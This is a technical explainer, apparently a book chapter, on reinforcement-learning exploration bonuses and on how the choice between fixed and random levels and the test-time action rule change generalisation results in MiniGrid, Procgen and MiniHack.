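If a paper leaves out a setting, the released code and the library version may show what it was. The library's current default is only a guess, because defaults change. When the missing setting is stickiness, training length or special access, it is safest to rerun both methods under the same rules.

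## Deciding whether levels are fixed or random

Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode, but in MiniGrid and Procgen the researcher decides whether the level changes between episodes. Single-level training uses the same level in every episode, a setup the literature calls a singleton environment. Multi-level training varies the level, so the agent has to learn behaviour that works on many levels.

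It is hard to predict whether fixed or random levels will make a task harder. Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that an agent without an exploration bonus solved a fixed MiniGrid maze but learned nothing when the maze changed every episode. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in Procgen Maze, where their agent without a bonus scored zero in one fixed maze but reached the goal half the time when it trained on many.

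### Setting the levels

In Procgen, two settings determine which levels an agent plays. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library, `num_levels` sets the number of different levels (0 means unlimited), and `start_level` sets the lowest level seed. With `start_level=0`, setting `num_levels=1` gives the same maze in every episode, and setting it to 200 gives the mazes with seeds 0 to 199.

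A third setting, `distribution_mode`, controls the difficulty. The documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, lists easy, hard, extreme, memory and exploration modes. Exploration mode uses hard levels and replaces `num_levels` with 1 and `start_level` with a seed picked for each game, so a researcher who asks for 200 levels in this mode gets only one.

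Procgen fixes these settings when it creates the environment. In a Procgen competition forum thread, *How are you enforcing the usage of 200 training seeds once submitted?*, a participant points out that a reset cannot switch the environment to a particular seed, so switching requires closing it and creating a new one.

The levels can also come in a fixed order, which effectively makes them one long level. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, agents trained this way mastered the first several levels in most games, which looked like progress, but did badly when the order became random.

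MiniGrid, by contrast, builds a new layout at each reset, using a random number generator that carries on from where it stopped. Passing a seed once, at the start of training, gives a repeatable series of different layouts. To keep one layout, the researcher has to pass the same seed at every reset. MiniGrid's `ReseedWrapper` does this automatically and can cycle through a list of seeds.

Holding the seed can have side effects:

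- If the researcher seeds a batch of parallel copies with one number, Gymnasium gives each copy a different seed. Eight copies then train on eight layouts.
- If the level seed is the same number as the training seed, each training run gets its own level. Differences between runs then mix luck in training with differences in how hard the levels are.
- Moving obstacles in MiniGrid use the same generator as the layout, so the same actions produce the same obstacle movements in every episode. The agent can memorise them, much as the Brute memorises an Atari game.

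### What happens to a visit count

The number of levels directly affects a count bonus. Suppose each level has 100 cells and the agent makes one million visits, spread evenly over every cell of every level. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to one cell of one level.

| Levels | Visits per cell | Bonus for a familiar cell | Bonus for a new cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
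| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one level, the bonus for a new cell is a hundred times the bonus for a familiar one, which strongly draws the agent to unvisited cells. With 200 levels, the ratio is about seven. With 10,000, the agent has seen each cell only once, so the bonus no longer distinguishes new cells from old ones and is the same for almost any move.

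This calculation assumes that the agent can tell the levels apart. If it counts only coordinates, all the levels share the same 100 counters, and the bonus is 0.01 for every cell however many levels there are. The bonus then fails in the opposite way, because the agent treats every cell of a new maze as already visited.

An episodic count, which restarts each episode, avoids both problems. With a bonus of 1/√N_ep, where N_ep is that count for the current cell, an agent that paces between two cells for a 100-step episode earns about 26 in total, while one that enters 100 different cells earns 100. These totals are the same whether there is one level or 10,000.

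Real observations usually fall between the two extremes. In MiniGrid, the agent sees only a small part of the grid, so the same view can recur in many different layouts. On a MiniGrid task with twelve rooms, Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that the count, ICM and RND bonuses all became very small early in training, even though the layout changed every episode.

Irrelevant details can also distort a count. *Rank the Episodes* (Zha, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a short corridor in which the agent has to move right at every step to reach the goal in time. The third square takes one of ten appearances at random. A count treats these as ten separate states, each with a tenth of the visits, so the third square gives an exploration bonus about 3.2 times (√10) as large as that of a square visited equally often that always looks the same. The agent may stay there instead of going on to the goal.

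### RIDE and RAPID on MiniGrid

Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed the RIDE exploration bonus for levels that change. They compared it with count-based bonuses, RND and ICM, using IMPALA as the base algorithm and five training runs per method. The tasks included MultiRoom, where the agent crosses a chain of rooms by opening doors, and KeyCorridor, where it also has to find a key. With a new layout every episode, IMPALA without a bonus learned none of the tasks. The other bonuses worked on the easier ones, but on the hardest only RIDE earned any reward, even after more than 100 million frames.

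They then fixed the layout of one task, ObstructedMaze-2Dlh, and count-based exploration, RND and even plain IMPALA could now solve it. This is evidence that varying the layout made the task harder, though the fixed layout may have been an easy one.

A second comparison removed the task reward, so each agent trained on its bonus alone. Each trained for 50 million frames in a ten-room MultiRoom task, with 200 steps per episode. The table gives the farthest room each agent reached.

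| Bonus | One fixed maze | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10 | 10 |
| Counts | 9 | 4 |
| RND | 9 | 3 |
| ICM | 6 | 2 |

RIDE looks only slightly better than count-based exploration and RND on the fixed maze, but it gets more than twice as far as either when the mazes change. A researcher who tested only the fixed maze would have missed most of this difference.

The average bonus for each kind of action suggests why. In a seven-room maze, RIDE gave 0.049 for opening a door and 0.018 for moving forward. RND gave 0.0032 and 0.0026, so its bonuses for entering a new room and for taking another step in the same one differed little. All the methods could solve this task, however, so an uneven bonus helps but is not required.

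RAPID, the method of Zha and colleagues, judges whole episodes instead of single steps. After each episode it computes

S = w₀ · S_task + w₁ · S_local + w₂ · S_global

S_task is the episode's task return. S_local is the number of distinct states the agent visited divided by the total number of states in the episode, so it falls when the agent retraces its steps. S_global is the average of 1/√N over the states of the episode, where N is the number of visits to that state across all of training. The weights w set the balance among the three scores. RAPID stores the state-action pairs from the best-scoring episodes in a buffer of 10,000 and trains the agent to imitate them alongside its ordinary reinforcement learning.

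On a MultiRoom task with seven large rooms, RAPID needed at most a tenth of the experience that RIDE did. On the hardest KeyCorridor task, RAPID was the only method to reach the goal within 20 million steps. Zha and colleagues also removed parts of the score one at a time. The table gives the mean of the highest returns over training for the four tasks where removing the local score made a noticeable difference.

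| Task | Full RAPID | Without local score | Without global score | Without task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom-N10-S10 | 0.632 | 0.238 | 0.630 | 0.604 |
| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.633 | 0.613 |
| KeyCorridor-S3-R3 | 0.922 | 0.885 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| KeyCorridor-S4-R3 | 0.473 | 0.150 | 0.244 | 0.035 |

The local score matters most in the large MultiRoom tasks, where the global score adds almost nothing. On four other tasks, removing either score changed the result by at most 0.001, so those tasks were too easy to reveal differences between the versions.

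The buffer matters even more. When Zha and colleagues gave the agent the episode score as a reward and removed the imitation, returns fell to 0.018 or less on all eight tasks. RAPID's lead over RIDE therefore doesn't show that scoring whole episodes is better than giving a bonus at each step, because RAPID also reuses its best experience many times.

### Episodic or lasting novelty

In their 2022 paper on E3B, Henaff and colleagues removed the episodic count from RIDE and two similar methods, AGAC and NovelD. Without the count, which had looked like a safeguard, all three failed to learn on MiniGrid.

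In *Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two kinds of novelty more systematically by testing every combination of earlier methods' lasting and episodic bonuses on MiniGrid. Agents with episodic bonuses alone matched or beat the best earlier methods, while those with lasting bonuses alone made hardly any progress. The researchers concluded that the lasting bonuses did not measure the novelty of states accurately.

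A 2023 study by Henaff and colleagues partly supports the rule that fixed levels need lasting bonuses and random levels need episodic ones, and also shows when the rule fails. They varied only the number of maps in a MiniHack version of MultiRoom where touching a lava wall ends the episode. The lasting bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the agent's current coordinates over the whole of training. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a location in an episode and 0 afterwards.

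| Maps in training | Lasting bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |

These are mean rewards over five runs, with the spread between runs. The lasting bonus loses much of its value with three maps and nearly all of it with ten, far sooner than in the count example above, where ten levels still leave a thirtyfold difference between new and familiar cells. This is probably because the coordinates are the same on every map, so exploring one map uses up the bonus on all the others. Counting each map separately should help when there are only ten, but the agent would have to know which map it was on.

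When the bonuses were based on counts of the game's text messages instead of coordinates, the lasting bonus, previously useless, reached a nearly perfect 0.99 on an unlimited number of maps. The episodic bonus reached 0.59, with very large differences between runs. The maps and reward were unchanged, so the lasting bonus improved because of what was counted.

Henaff and colleagues explain this with a value function. Let ψ(s) be the feature that the bonus counts in state s, such as the coordinates or the message. For level c, they define

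V_c(z) = the lowest value of V\*(s) among the states s of level c that the agent can reach and for which ψ(s) = z

V\*(s) is the best return the agent can expect from state s onwards, and V_c(z) is high if seeing feature z guarantees that the agent is in a good position. The message "The door opens!" is a good sign on every map, so its V_c barely changes between levels. A lasting bonus will eventually lead the agent to try opening doors, and that habit will keep helping on later maps. If the features are coordinates, V_c changes a lot between levels because the goal moves. The agent may then use up the bonus in one corner long before a map puts the goal there.

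An episodic bonus doesn't depend on V_c staying the same, but it requires the agent to cover as much as possible within one episode. If the episode is too short for that, as in the corridor example from the same study, the agent can miss the goal every time.

The pattern has exceptions. A lasting bonus can work on a fixed level, but it isn't always the better choice. In a MultiRoom task with locked doors and a single fixed map, the episodic bonus scored 0.95 and the lasting one 0.72, with a large spread between runs. E3B, which is purely episodic, also solved two sparse-reward Doom tasks on fixed maps in the 2022 experiments.

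### Using both

Researchers who can't tell in advance how much their levels have in common can combine the two bonuses. Henaff and colleagues multiplied them, so the agent earned 1/√N on its first visit in an episode and nothing for later visits. With coordinates as the feature, the combined bonus scored 0.83 on unlimited MultiRoom maps, where the lasting bonus had scored zero, and 0.91 on the fixed corridor map, where the episodic bonus had scored 0.10.

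In a larger test on 16 MiniHack tasks with five runs each, it mattered how the episodic and lasting bonuses were combined. Multiplying E3B by RND or by NovelD's lasting part gave significantly higher medians and interquartile means than E3B alone, while adding the same bonuses gave no meaningful improvement. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the episodic bonus comes to dominate a sum because it resets each episode while the lasting bonus shrinks during training. In a product, the lasting bonus still affects which states receive larger bonuses, however small it gets.

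The product of the E3B and RND bonuses was safer than either bonus alone but not always the best. In Habitat, which simulates the insides of real buildings, E3B explored the most of the three, followed by the product and then RND. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND did well, E3B did badly, and the product came close to RND. Each of these comparisons had only three runs.

Yuan and colleagues tested combinations of bonuses in Super Mario Bros. without the task reward, both on the first level and with a level drawn at random each episode. On random levels, E3B and RIDE were the best single bonuses and also formed the best pair. Yuan and colleagues count RIDE as a lasting bonus and E3B as an episodic one, but Henaff and colleagues' classification makes both episodic. The result may therefore be better evidence for combining two different episodic bonuses than for mixing timescales.

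*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) also favours combinations, arguing that a bonus with a single motivation copes poorly with complex and changing environments. That is plausible, but the case for a hybrid is strongest when the same agents train on both fixed and varying levels. Few recent papers seem to make that comparison, and the 2023 table covering one, three, five, ten and unlimited maps is still unusually clear evidence.

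### Counting features chosen by hand

The choice of feature can also make a comparison unfair. MiniHack gives the agent a symbolic map, a list of statistics and a text message. The statistics include a clock, so no two observations in an episode are the same. A method that counts whole observations therefore gives every state an episodic count of 1, which makes the count useless.

Henaff and colleagues showed how much depends on working around this problem. They used NovelD, which rewards the agent when the RND error rises from one state to the next, but only on the first visit to the new state in an episode. They varied what counted as a visit and tested each version on nine navigation tasks and seven tasks that require a skill, such as using a magic object.

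| What the episodic bonus counts | Navigation tasks | Skill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole observation | Poor | Poor |
| The agent's coordinates | Excellent | Fails on all |
| The text message | Poor | Very good |
| E3B, with learned features | Good | Good |

A researcher can choose to count coordinates because they know the task is about navigation, or messages because they know messages reveal progress. The agent would not normally have this knowledge. If one method counts coordinates and another has to learn its own features, the scores partly measure how well the researcher understood the task.

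The criticism is stronger for MiniGrid than for MiniHack. MiniHack includes the agent's coordinates in its observations, so counting them only points the agent to information it already has. In MiniGrid, the agent's usual view does not contain its coordinates, so reading them from the simulator gives it new information. Using coordinates may be reasonable for a robot with a reliable positioning system, provided that the rival methods have them too.

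In Habitat, comparing full camera images was too slow for NovelD's count, so Henaff and colleagues shrank the images by a factor of 1,000 and added the position and compass heading. A different factor would have changed which views counted as the same, so anyone reproducing a count bonus needs the exact input to the counter as well as the formula.

Learned features aren't always better. Replacing E3B's features with those of a fixed random network made it significantly worse on MiniHack, but random features worked best on Montezuma's Revenge. A fair test gives every method the same counted feature where possible and includes a version that uses only what the agent observes.

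### One maze and many mazes in RLeXplore

Yuan and colleagues ran the clearest test of both designs on Procgen. They trained PPO for 25 million steps, with and without bonuses, on one hard maze and on many mazes. The learning curves average five runs.

They also compared two ways of combining the bonus with the task reward. PPO trains a value network to predict future reward, and scores each action by how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. The simple method adds the bonus to the task reward and predicts the sum. The alternative gives the network two outputs, or value heads, one for each kind of reward. PPO then scores each action separately for the task and the bonus, and adds the two scores to update the policy. Separate predictions may help because the bonus fades as the agent learns, while the task reward for reaching the goal does not.

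| Training levels | PPO without a bonus | Bonus, one value head | Bonus, two value heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard maze | Zero | Occasionally above zero | Much better |
| Many mazes | Reaches the goal about half the time | Little gain | Better than one head, but little gain over no bonus |

In the single maze, both the bonus and the value heads mattered. Testing with only one value head might have suggested that exploration bonuses barely work there, even though much of the problem was how PPO learned from them.

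According to the paper's main text, every method outperforms the agent without a bonus, most clearly in the single maze, but the figure caption reports that the bonuses don't significantly outperform it across many mazes. Both could be true if the bonuses had a small lead, but someone who read only the text would get too favourable an impression of them. The paper's separate table for 200 mazes fits the caption better. It gives mean returns of 4.1 to 5.9 for three bonuses, and reaching the cheese is worth 10 in the standard game, so these agents also succeeded roughly half the time.

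The number of mazes is also unclear. The main text mentions 200, but also describes a different maze in each episode. The table of environments lists `num_levels` values of 200 and 0, and the label on the learning curves refers to all mazes. The number matters for lasting bonuses because it determines how often the agent returns to the same maze. An episode has at most 500 steps, so 25 million steps contain at least 50,000 episodes. The agent would see each maze at least 250 times on average if there were 200, but would almost never see the same maze twice if the number were unlimited.

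### Why the two designs can disagree

Yuan and colleagues attribute the half-time success to easy levels, in which the goal happens to be near the start. Even a small share of easy levels can give the agent enough successes to learn from. Suppose random play reaches the goal in 10% of episodes on 2% of the mazes, and never on the rest. Over 10,000 episodes on randomly chosen mazes, the agent finds the goal about 20 times. From those successes it may learn to head for the goal, which then helps in harder mazes. If the researcher instead uses a single randomly chosen maze throughout, there is a 98% chance that random play never finds the goal.

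So training on many levels can remove the difficulty that an exploration bonus is supposed to solve, because the agent learns from the easy levels and needs the bonus less. This probably explains why the agent without a bonus did better on many Procgen mazes than on one.

The MiniGrid result went the other way, but the two results are compatible. Once an agent has found the goal on a fixed map, it can reach it again by repeating the same moves. When the map changes, a single success teaches it much less. A fixed level is therefore easier if the agent can occasionally find the reward, but can be much harder if it can't. Each study's conclusion is based on one fixed level, so neither can show how typical its level was.

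The obvious remedy is to train separate agents on several fixed levels. Ten levels would show whether a bonus helps on most of them or only on one. Before seeing any results, the researcher should choose the seeds by a rule, such as taking the first ten levels on which random play fails in 10,000 episodes. Procgen's exploration mode offers a convenient standard level, but there is only one per game, and it was chosen for being hard to explore.

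### What each design can support

A gain from an exploration bonus supports a different claim under each design:

| Training levels | What a gain supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed level | The bonus helps on this level | Whether it helps on any other, and whether the agent has only memorised a route |
| Several fixed levels, with separate agents | The bonus helps on a known share of these levels | Whether one agent could learn them all |
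| A set of levels, such as 200, for one agent | The bonus helps an agent learn many levels that it can revisit | How the agent would do outside the set |
| A new level every episode | The bonus helps an agent learn behaviour that works across levels | Whether it helps on the hard levels or mainly on the easy ones |

Results that show little or no gain need to be interpreted with the same care. The lasting bonus scored zero on unlimited MultiRoom maps when it counted coordinates, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on a single fixed map. The small average gains across many Procgen mazes don't show that bonuses are useless in the hardest ones, because an average can hide a gain in a few mazes.

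The right design depends on the intended use. If a robot will always work in the same warehouse, memorising the layout is useful, so it is fair to train and test on a single level. A robot that has to search unfamiliar houses needs training on multiple levels and a test on levels it has never seen.

When training on multiple levels, it helps to save each episode's level seed along with its return. The researcher can then rebuild each maze, measure the shortest path from start to goal, and plot success rate against that distance, with and without the bonus. If the two curves differ only at long distances, the bonus is helping where exploration is hard. If they differ only at short distances, it is probably doing something else, such as speeding up learning once the agent has found the goal.

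## Measuring performance on unseen levels

An agent that does well on 200 mazes may have learned how to get through a maze, or it may have memorised 200 routes. Researchers tell these apart by testing it on held-out levels, which it never met in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two scores:

gap = mean return on training levels − mean return on held-out levels

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced an extreme gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. They hid the walls and the cheese in Procgen Maze, so the agent saw only its own position, and gave the agent a memory. It learned to solve 85% of its 128 training mazes because it could identify each maze from its own movements. In new mazes it did about as well as a random policy.

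*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* recommends two versions of the Procgen test, easy and hard. The agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy version, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard version. Both versions test the agent on levels drawn from the generator's full range, which includes the training levels, but there are so many level seeds that the overlap is negligible. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows the easy version, with training on the first 200 levels and the final score averaged over 100 episodes.

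Some researchers use very different numbers of training and test levels. Moulin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained CoinRun agents on 20 levels for 150,000 steps and tested them on 500 new ones. They trained each MiniGrid agent on a single level and tested it on 1,000. They were trying to predict generalisation from an agent's network weights and wanted some MiniGrid agents that generalised badly, so a single training level suited them. But a CoinRun score after training on 20 levels is weak evidence of the score after training on 200.

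MiniGrid's smaller tasks also have few possible layouts, so two level seeds can produce the same grid. Moulin and colleagues added random noise to the observations to make sure the test was new. The noise changes what the agent sees but doesn't change a repeated layout, so comparing layouts directly is safer.

### How many levels it takes to close the gap

CoinRun, later one of the 16 Procgen games, is a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on CoinRun training sets of different sizes. They did the same in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs for CoinRun and three for RandomMazes.

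| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, held-out | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

A CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between its success rates on training and new levels was under two percentage points. In RandomMazes the gap was still about 12 points at 16,000 levels, so the number of training levels needed to generalize well depends heavily on the game.

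The gap also depends on the network. These agents used the image-processing network from IMPALA. With the smaller network from the original DQN and the same learning algorithm, the gap at 500 CoinRun levels was 27 points instead of 19.

The gap between training and held-out scores can also narrow because the agent gets worse at its training levels. In a harder variant called CoinRun-Platforms, increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 1,600 cut the gap from 11.8 points to 1.5. The held-out score rose from 2.2 to 8.9, but the training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. With still more levels, both scores rose. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to act as a curriculum.

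The Procgen experiments extended this to all 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and four runs each. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents overfitted badly to small sets in almost every game, and that closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The 500-level protocol therefore leaves a gap by design. Agents start to generalise at around that number of levels, which gives better methods room to show an improvement.

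### A small gap can mean a bad agent

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a random policy has no generalisation gap. In their own results on the Procgen game Miner, their method EDE scored 1.1 on training levels and 0.7 on held-out ones, while PPO scored 11.7 and 8.4. EDE's gap is 0.4 and PPO's is 3.3, so ranking the two by gap would favour EDE, even though it had barely learned to play.

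Reporting both returns solves part of this problem. Readers also need to know what an agent would score without having learned anything, which in Procgen is often well above zero. The Procgen team trained policies that could not see the screen and used their scores as the bottom of its scale. In Maze, where the cheese is worth 10 points, a blind policy gets about 5 in easy mode and 4 in hard mode. PPO's held-out score of 5.6 in easy mode is barely better. The returns of 4.1 to 5.9 that Yuan and colleagues reported for three exploration bonuses on 200 mazes also look much less impressive next to the blind policy's scores.

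A simpler reference is the random floor, the return of a policy that acts uniformly at random on the same levels. It takes minutes to measure. Keshari (2026) measured it for eight Procgen games in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* and found that some standard-looking results were no better than chance.

### Two scores from one trained agent

At test time, a researcher can sample from a PPO agent's action probabilities, as in training, or always take the most probable action. Keshari found that this choice can determine whether an agent looks competent.

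Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps. The experiment used two versions of the encoder, the part of the network that turns the screen into features, and three training seeds for each, for a total of six runs per game. Keshari then tested every final network on 100 held-out levels under both action rules. Each test used three seeded draws of levels with 128 episodes per draw, and the random policy played the same draws.

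| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, networks that sampled their actions scored five times as high as a random policy. When the same networks always took their most probable action, they scored about half as high as a random policy in all six runs. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling in every run. Because the better method differed between the two games, no correction factor could convert one kind of score into the other.

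In Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem, the sampled policy was statistically indistinguishable from random play, but the data were too noisy to show that the two were equally good. Based on rewards of 10 for finishing a level and 0 otherwise, the trained agent finished about 29% of the held-out levels and the random one about 32%. Always taking the most probable action cut the trained agent's rate to about 5%. Results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive, partly because the two encoders performed very differently. In the other five games, the sampled policy was clearly better than random play after a correction for testing eight games.

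A trained agent can do worse than chance if it always takes its most probable action. Procgen levels are deterministic, so if an agent without memory walks into a wall and nothing on the screen changes, it will choose the same action again and can stay there until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions will eventually do something else. Keshari suggests a similar explanation but did not isolate it.

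Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 15% to each of three identical "left" actions and 20% to "up". Left has a total probability of 45%, but the most probable single action is up. Keshari tested this by adding together the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor, at 0.47 and 0.08, so duplicate actions are probably not the main problem.

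Duplicate actions also make high entropy, a common diagnostic, a misleading sign that training has failed. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, from 0 when one action is certain to 2.71 when 15 actions are equally likely. With cut-offs that Keshari chose, high entropy flagged six of the eight games as failures, but the sampled policies in four of those six were clearly above the floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from actions with identical effects.

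### What the floor does to the gap

The rule for choosing actions changes the generalisation gap as well as the scores. In Heist, the gap was 1.54 when the agent sampled its actions and 0.71 when it always took the most probable one. Both scores behind the 0.71 gap were below chance, so the smaller gap is not evidence of better generalisation.

The floor set by random play can also differ between the two sets of levels. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. That difference of 0.39 is within the noise, but it is a quarter of the trained agent's gap, so it is worth measuring the floor on both sets.

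Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps in three games. In Heist, the sampled return rose to 6.94 on training levels, far above the floor, but was 3.00 on held-out levels. What the agents learned from their 200 training levels did not measurably help on new ones. These runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the longer training was not the only change.

### What twelve codebases do

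Keshari checked the released evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions for agents that learn a policy directly, such as PPO agents. In nine of the eleven, the code that runs the test does not explicitly specify sampling. Three of these projects inherit it from a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step of the training loop.

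Comparisons among those projects are probably sound, since they all follow the same rule. But a newcomer might test a PPO agent by always taking its most probable action, perhaps because that seems the natural way to evaluate a finished policy, and then compare the result with published scores. In Miner, this mistake could make a good agent look worse than a random one.

Six of the codebases also report a running average over recent test episodes collected during training. The network changes while those episodes accumulate, so the average mixes results from different versions of the agent. The audit covered only code, and Keshari does not claim any published score is wrong.

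### The draw of test levels

Procgen selects test levels with a random number generator that has no fixed seed unless the researcher sets one. Two tests of the same network can therefore use different levels.

Keshari compared the two encoders on Heist after 25 million steps, and their held-out returns were about 2.7 and 3.3. Tested separately, the three draws of levels gave p-values from 0.028 to 0.27 for this difference. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the encoders were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The same trained networks could therefore differ significantly on one draw of levels but not on another.

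If an agent wins 10 points on 30% of levels and nothing on the rest, its average score has a standard error of about 0.4 points over 128 independent episodes and nearly 0.5 over 100. Detecting a half-point difference in a game like Heist therefore takes many more test episodes, several draws, or both. Repeated tests of one network don't count as extra training runs, because they don't show how another run would have turned out.

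### How far to trust these results

The agents trained for only 8 million steps and averaged 0.19 on held-out levels, on Procgen's scale where 0 is the blind policy and 1 is roughly the best achievable score. Keshari also left out the usual rescaling of rewards, which may have held them back. Well-trained policies tend to put more probability on a single action, so the two action rules should differ less. The rules scored similarly in StarPilot, where the policy did this more than any of the other seven. But in Heist the problem persisted at 25 million steps, when always taking the most probable action still scored only 0.92.

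The study had only six runs per game at 8 million steps, and Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first set of results. Keshari discloses this and does not call the plan a pre-registration. Under the most-probable-action rule, two games were significantly below the floor, but a looser test would have put three at or below it. The Miner and Heist findings don't depend on the choice of test. The study covers only PPO and half of the Procgen games, excluding Maze.

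### Exploring in training to do better in testing

Exploration could improve scores on held-out levels even if it doesn't improve training scores. Cobbe and colleagues found an early hint of this in CoinRun, where agents made to act more randomly in training did better on new levels. The added randomness helped more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout or altering the images.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in the same corner and the goal is in an adjacent corner. In the test, the agent starts in a different corner. An agent that finds the direct route in training has solved its task and has no reason to visit the rest of the grid, where the test begins.

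They compared epsilon-greedy exploration with a rule that picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a))

Here Q is the estimated value of action a in state s, N is the number of times the agent has tried that action there, t is the number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Both methods learned the training task quickly. Over 100 runs, the count-based rule reliably found the best route from the new corner, while epsilon-greedy did much worse and its results varied a lot. The agent stored a separate value for every state and action, so the difference was not due to better image recognition.

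EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) applies the same principle to Procgen. It trains several predictors of future return and favours actions for which their predictions differ, since a difference suggests that more experience would help. The method is designed to exclude uncertainty from not knowing which level the agent is in. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, with five runs per game, and tuned it only on BigFish. Its median score across the 16 games was almost three times that of its base algorithm, QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of returns.

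The average hides some very poor results. In Maze, for example, EDE scored 3.4 on held-out levels, while PPO scored 5.5. Jiang and colleagues think that algorithms that learn action values, such as QR-DQN, still struggle in games that need long-range planning. If so, the poor scores are mostly due to the base algorithm.

The way EDE chooses actions during testing may also contribute to its poor results in some games. Keshari's audit found that the EDE code picks the highest-valued action 95% of the time in testing and a random one otherwise. The games where EDE does badly include Miner and Heist, where PPO scored below the floor when it took its most probable action. Testing the trained EDE agents with more random actions would show how much the action rule affects their scores.

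### Exploring during the test

ExpGen (Explore to Generalize), the method of Zisselman and colleagues, explores during the test itself. It works as follows:

1. Train one agent only to explore. Its bonus is the logarithm of the distance between the current screen and the second most similar earlier screen in the episode. This agent has a memory.
2. Train ten ordinary PPO agents on the task reward.
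3. At each step of a test, check whether enough of the ten agree on an action. In Maze, six have to agree.
4. If they do, take that action. If they don't, let the exploring agent take over for a short, random number of steps.

The method relies on exploration carrying over to new levels better than reward-seeking does. In Maze, the exploring agent's bonus was only 1.7% lower on new levels, while the task return of an agent trained on reward fell by 38.8%. An appendix gives a drop of 7.7% for the exploring agent with the settings Zisselman and colleagues adopted, and 12.7% to 19.7% with others. They suggest that a route to the cheese is easy to memorise, whereas a policy that covers the whole maze contains no information about where the cheese was. The exploring agent learns to avoid the cheese, because reaching it would end the episode and stop the bonus.

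The table compares the methods after training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps. Each cell gives the training score and then the held-out score. The PPO and ExpGen figures are averages of ten runs, and the EDE figures are averages of five.

| Game | Blind policy | PPO | EDE | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 9.1 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 3.4 | 9.6 / 8.3 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 6.1 / 2.4 | 7.2 / 1.5 | 9.4 / 7.4 |
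| Miner | 1.5 | 11.3 / 7.8 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 9.0 / 8.0 |
| BigFish | 1 | 8.9 / 2.9 | 27.5 / 22.1 | 7.0 / 6.0 |

In Maze, ExpGen beats PPO by 0.5 points on training levels and by 2.7 points on held-out ones. Scoring only the training levels would have missed most of that benefit. On held-out levels, EDE scores below the blind policy in three of these four games but is by far the best method in BigFish. Exploration therefore helps generalisation only with some methods and in some games.

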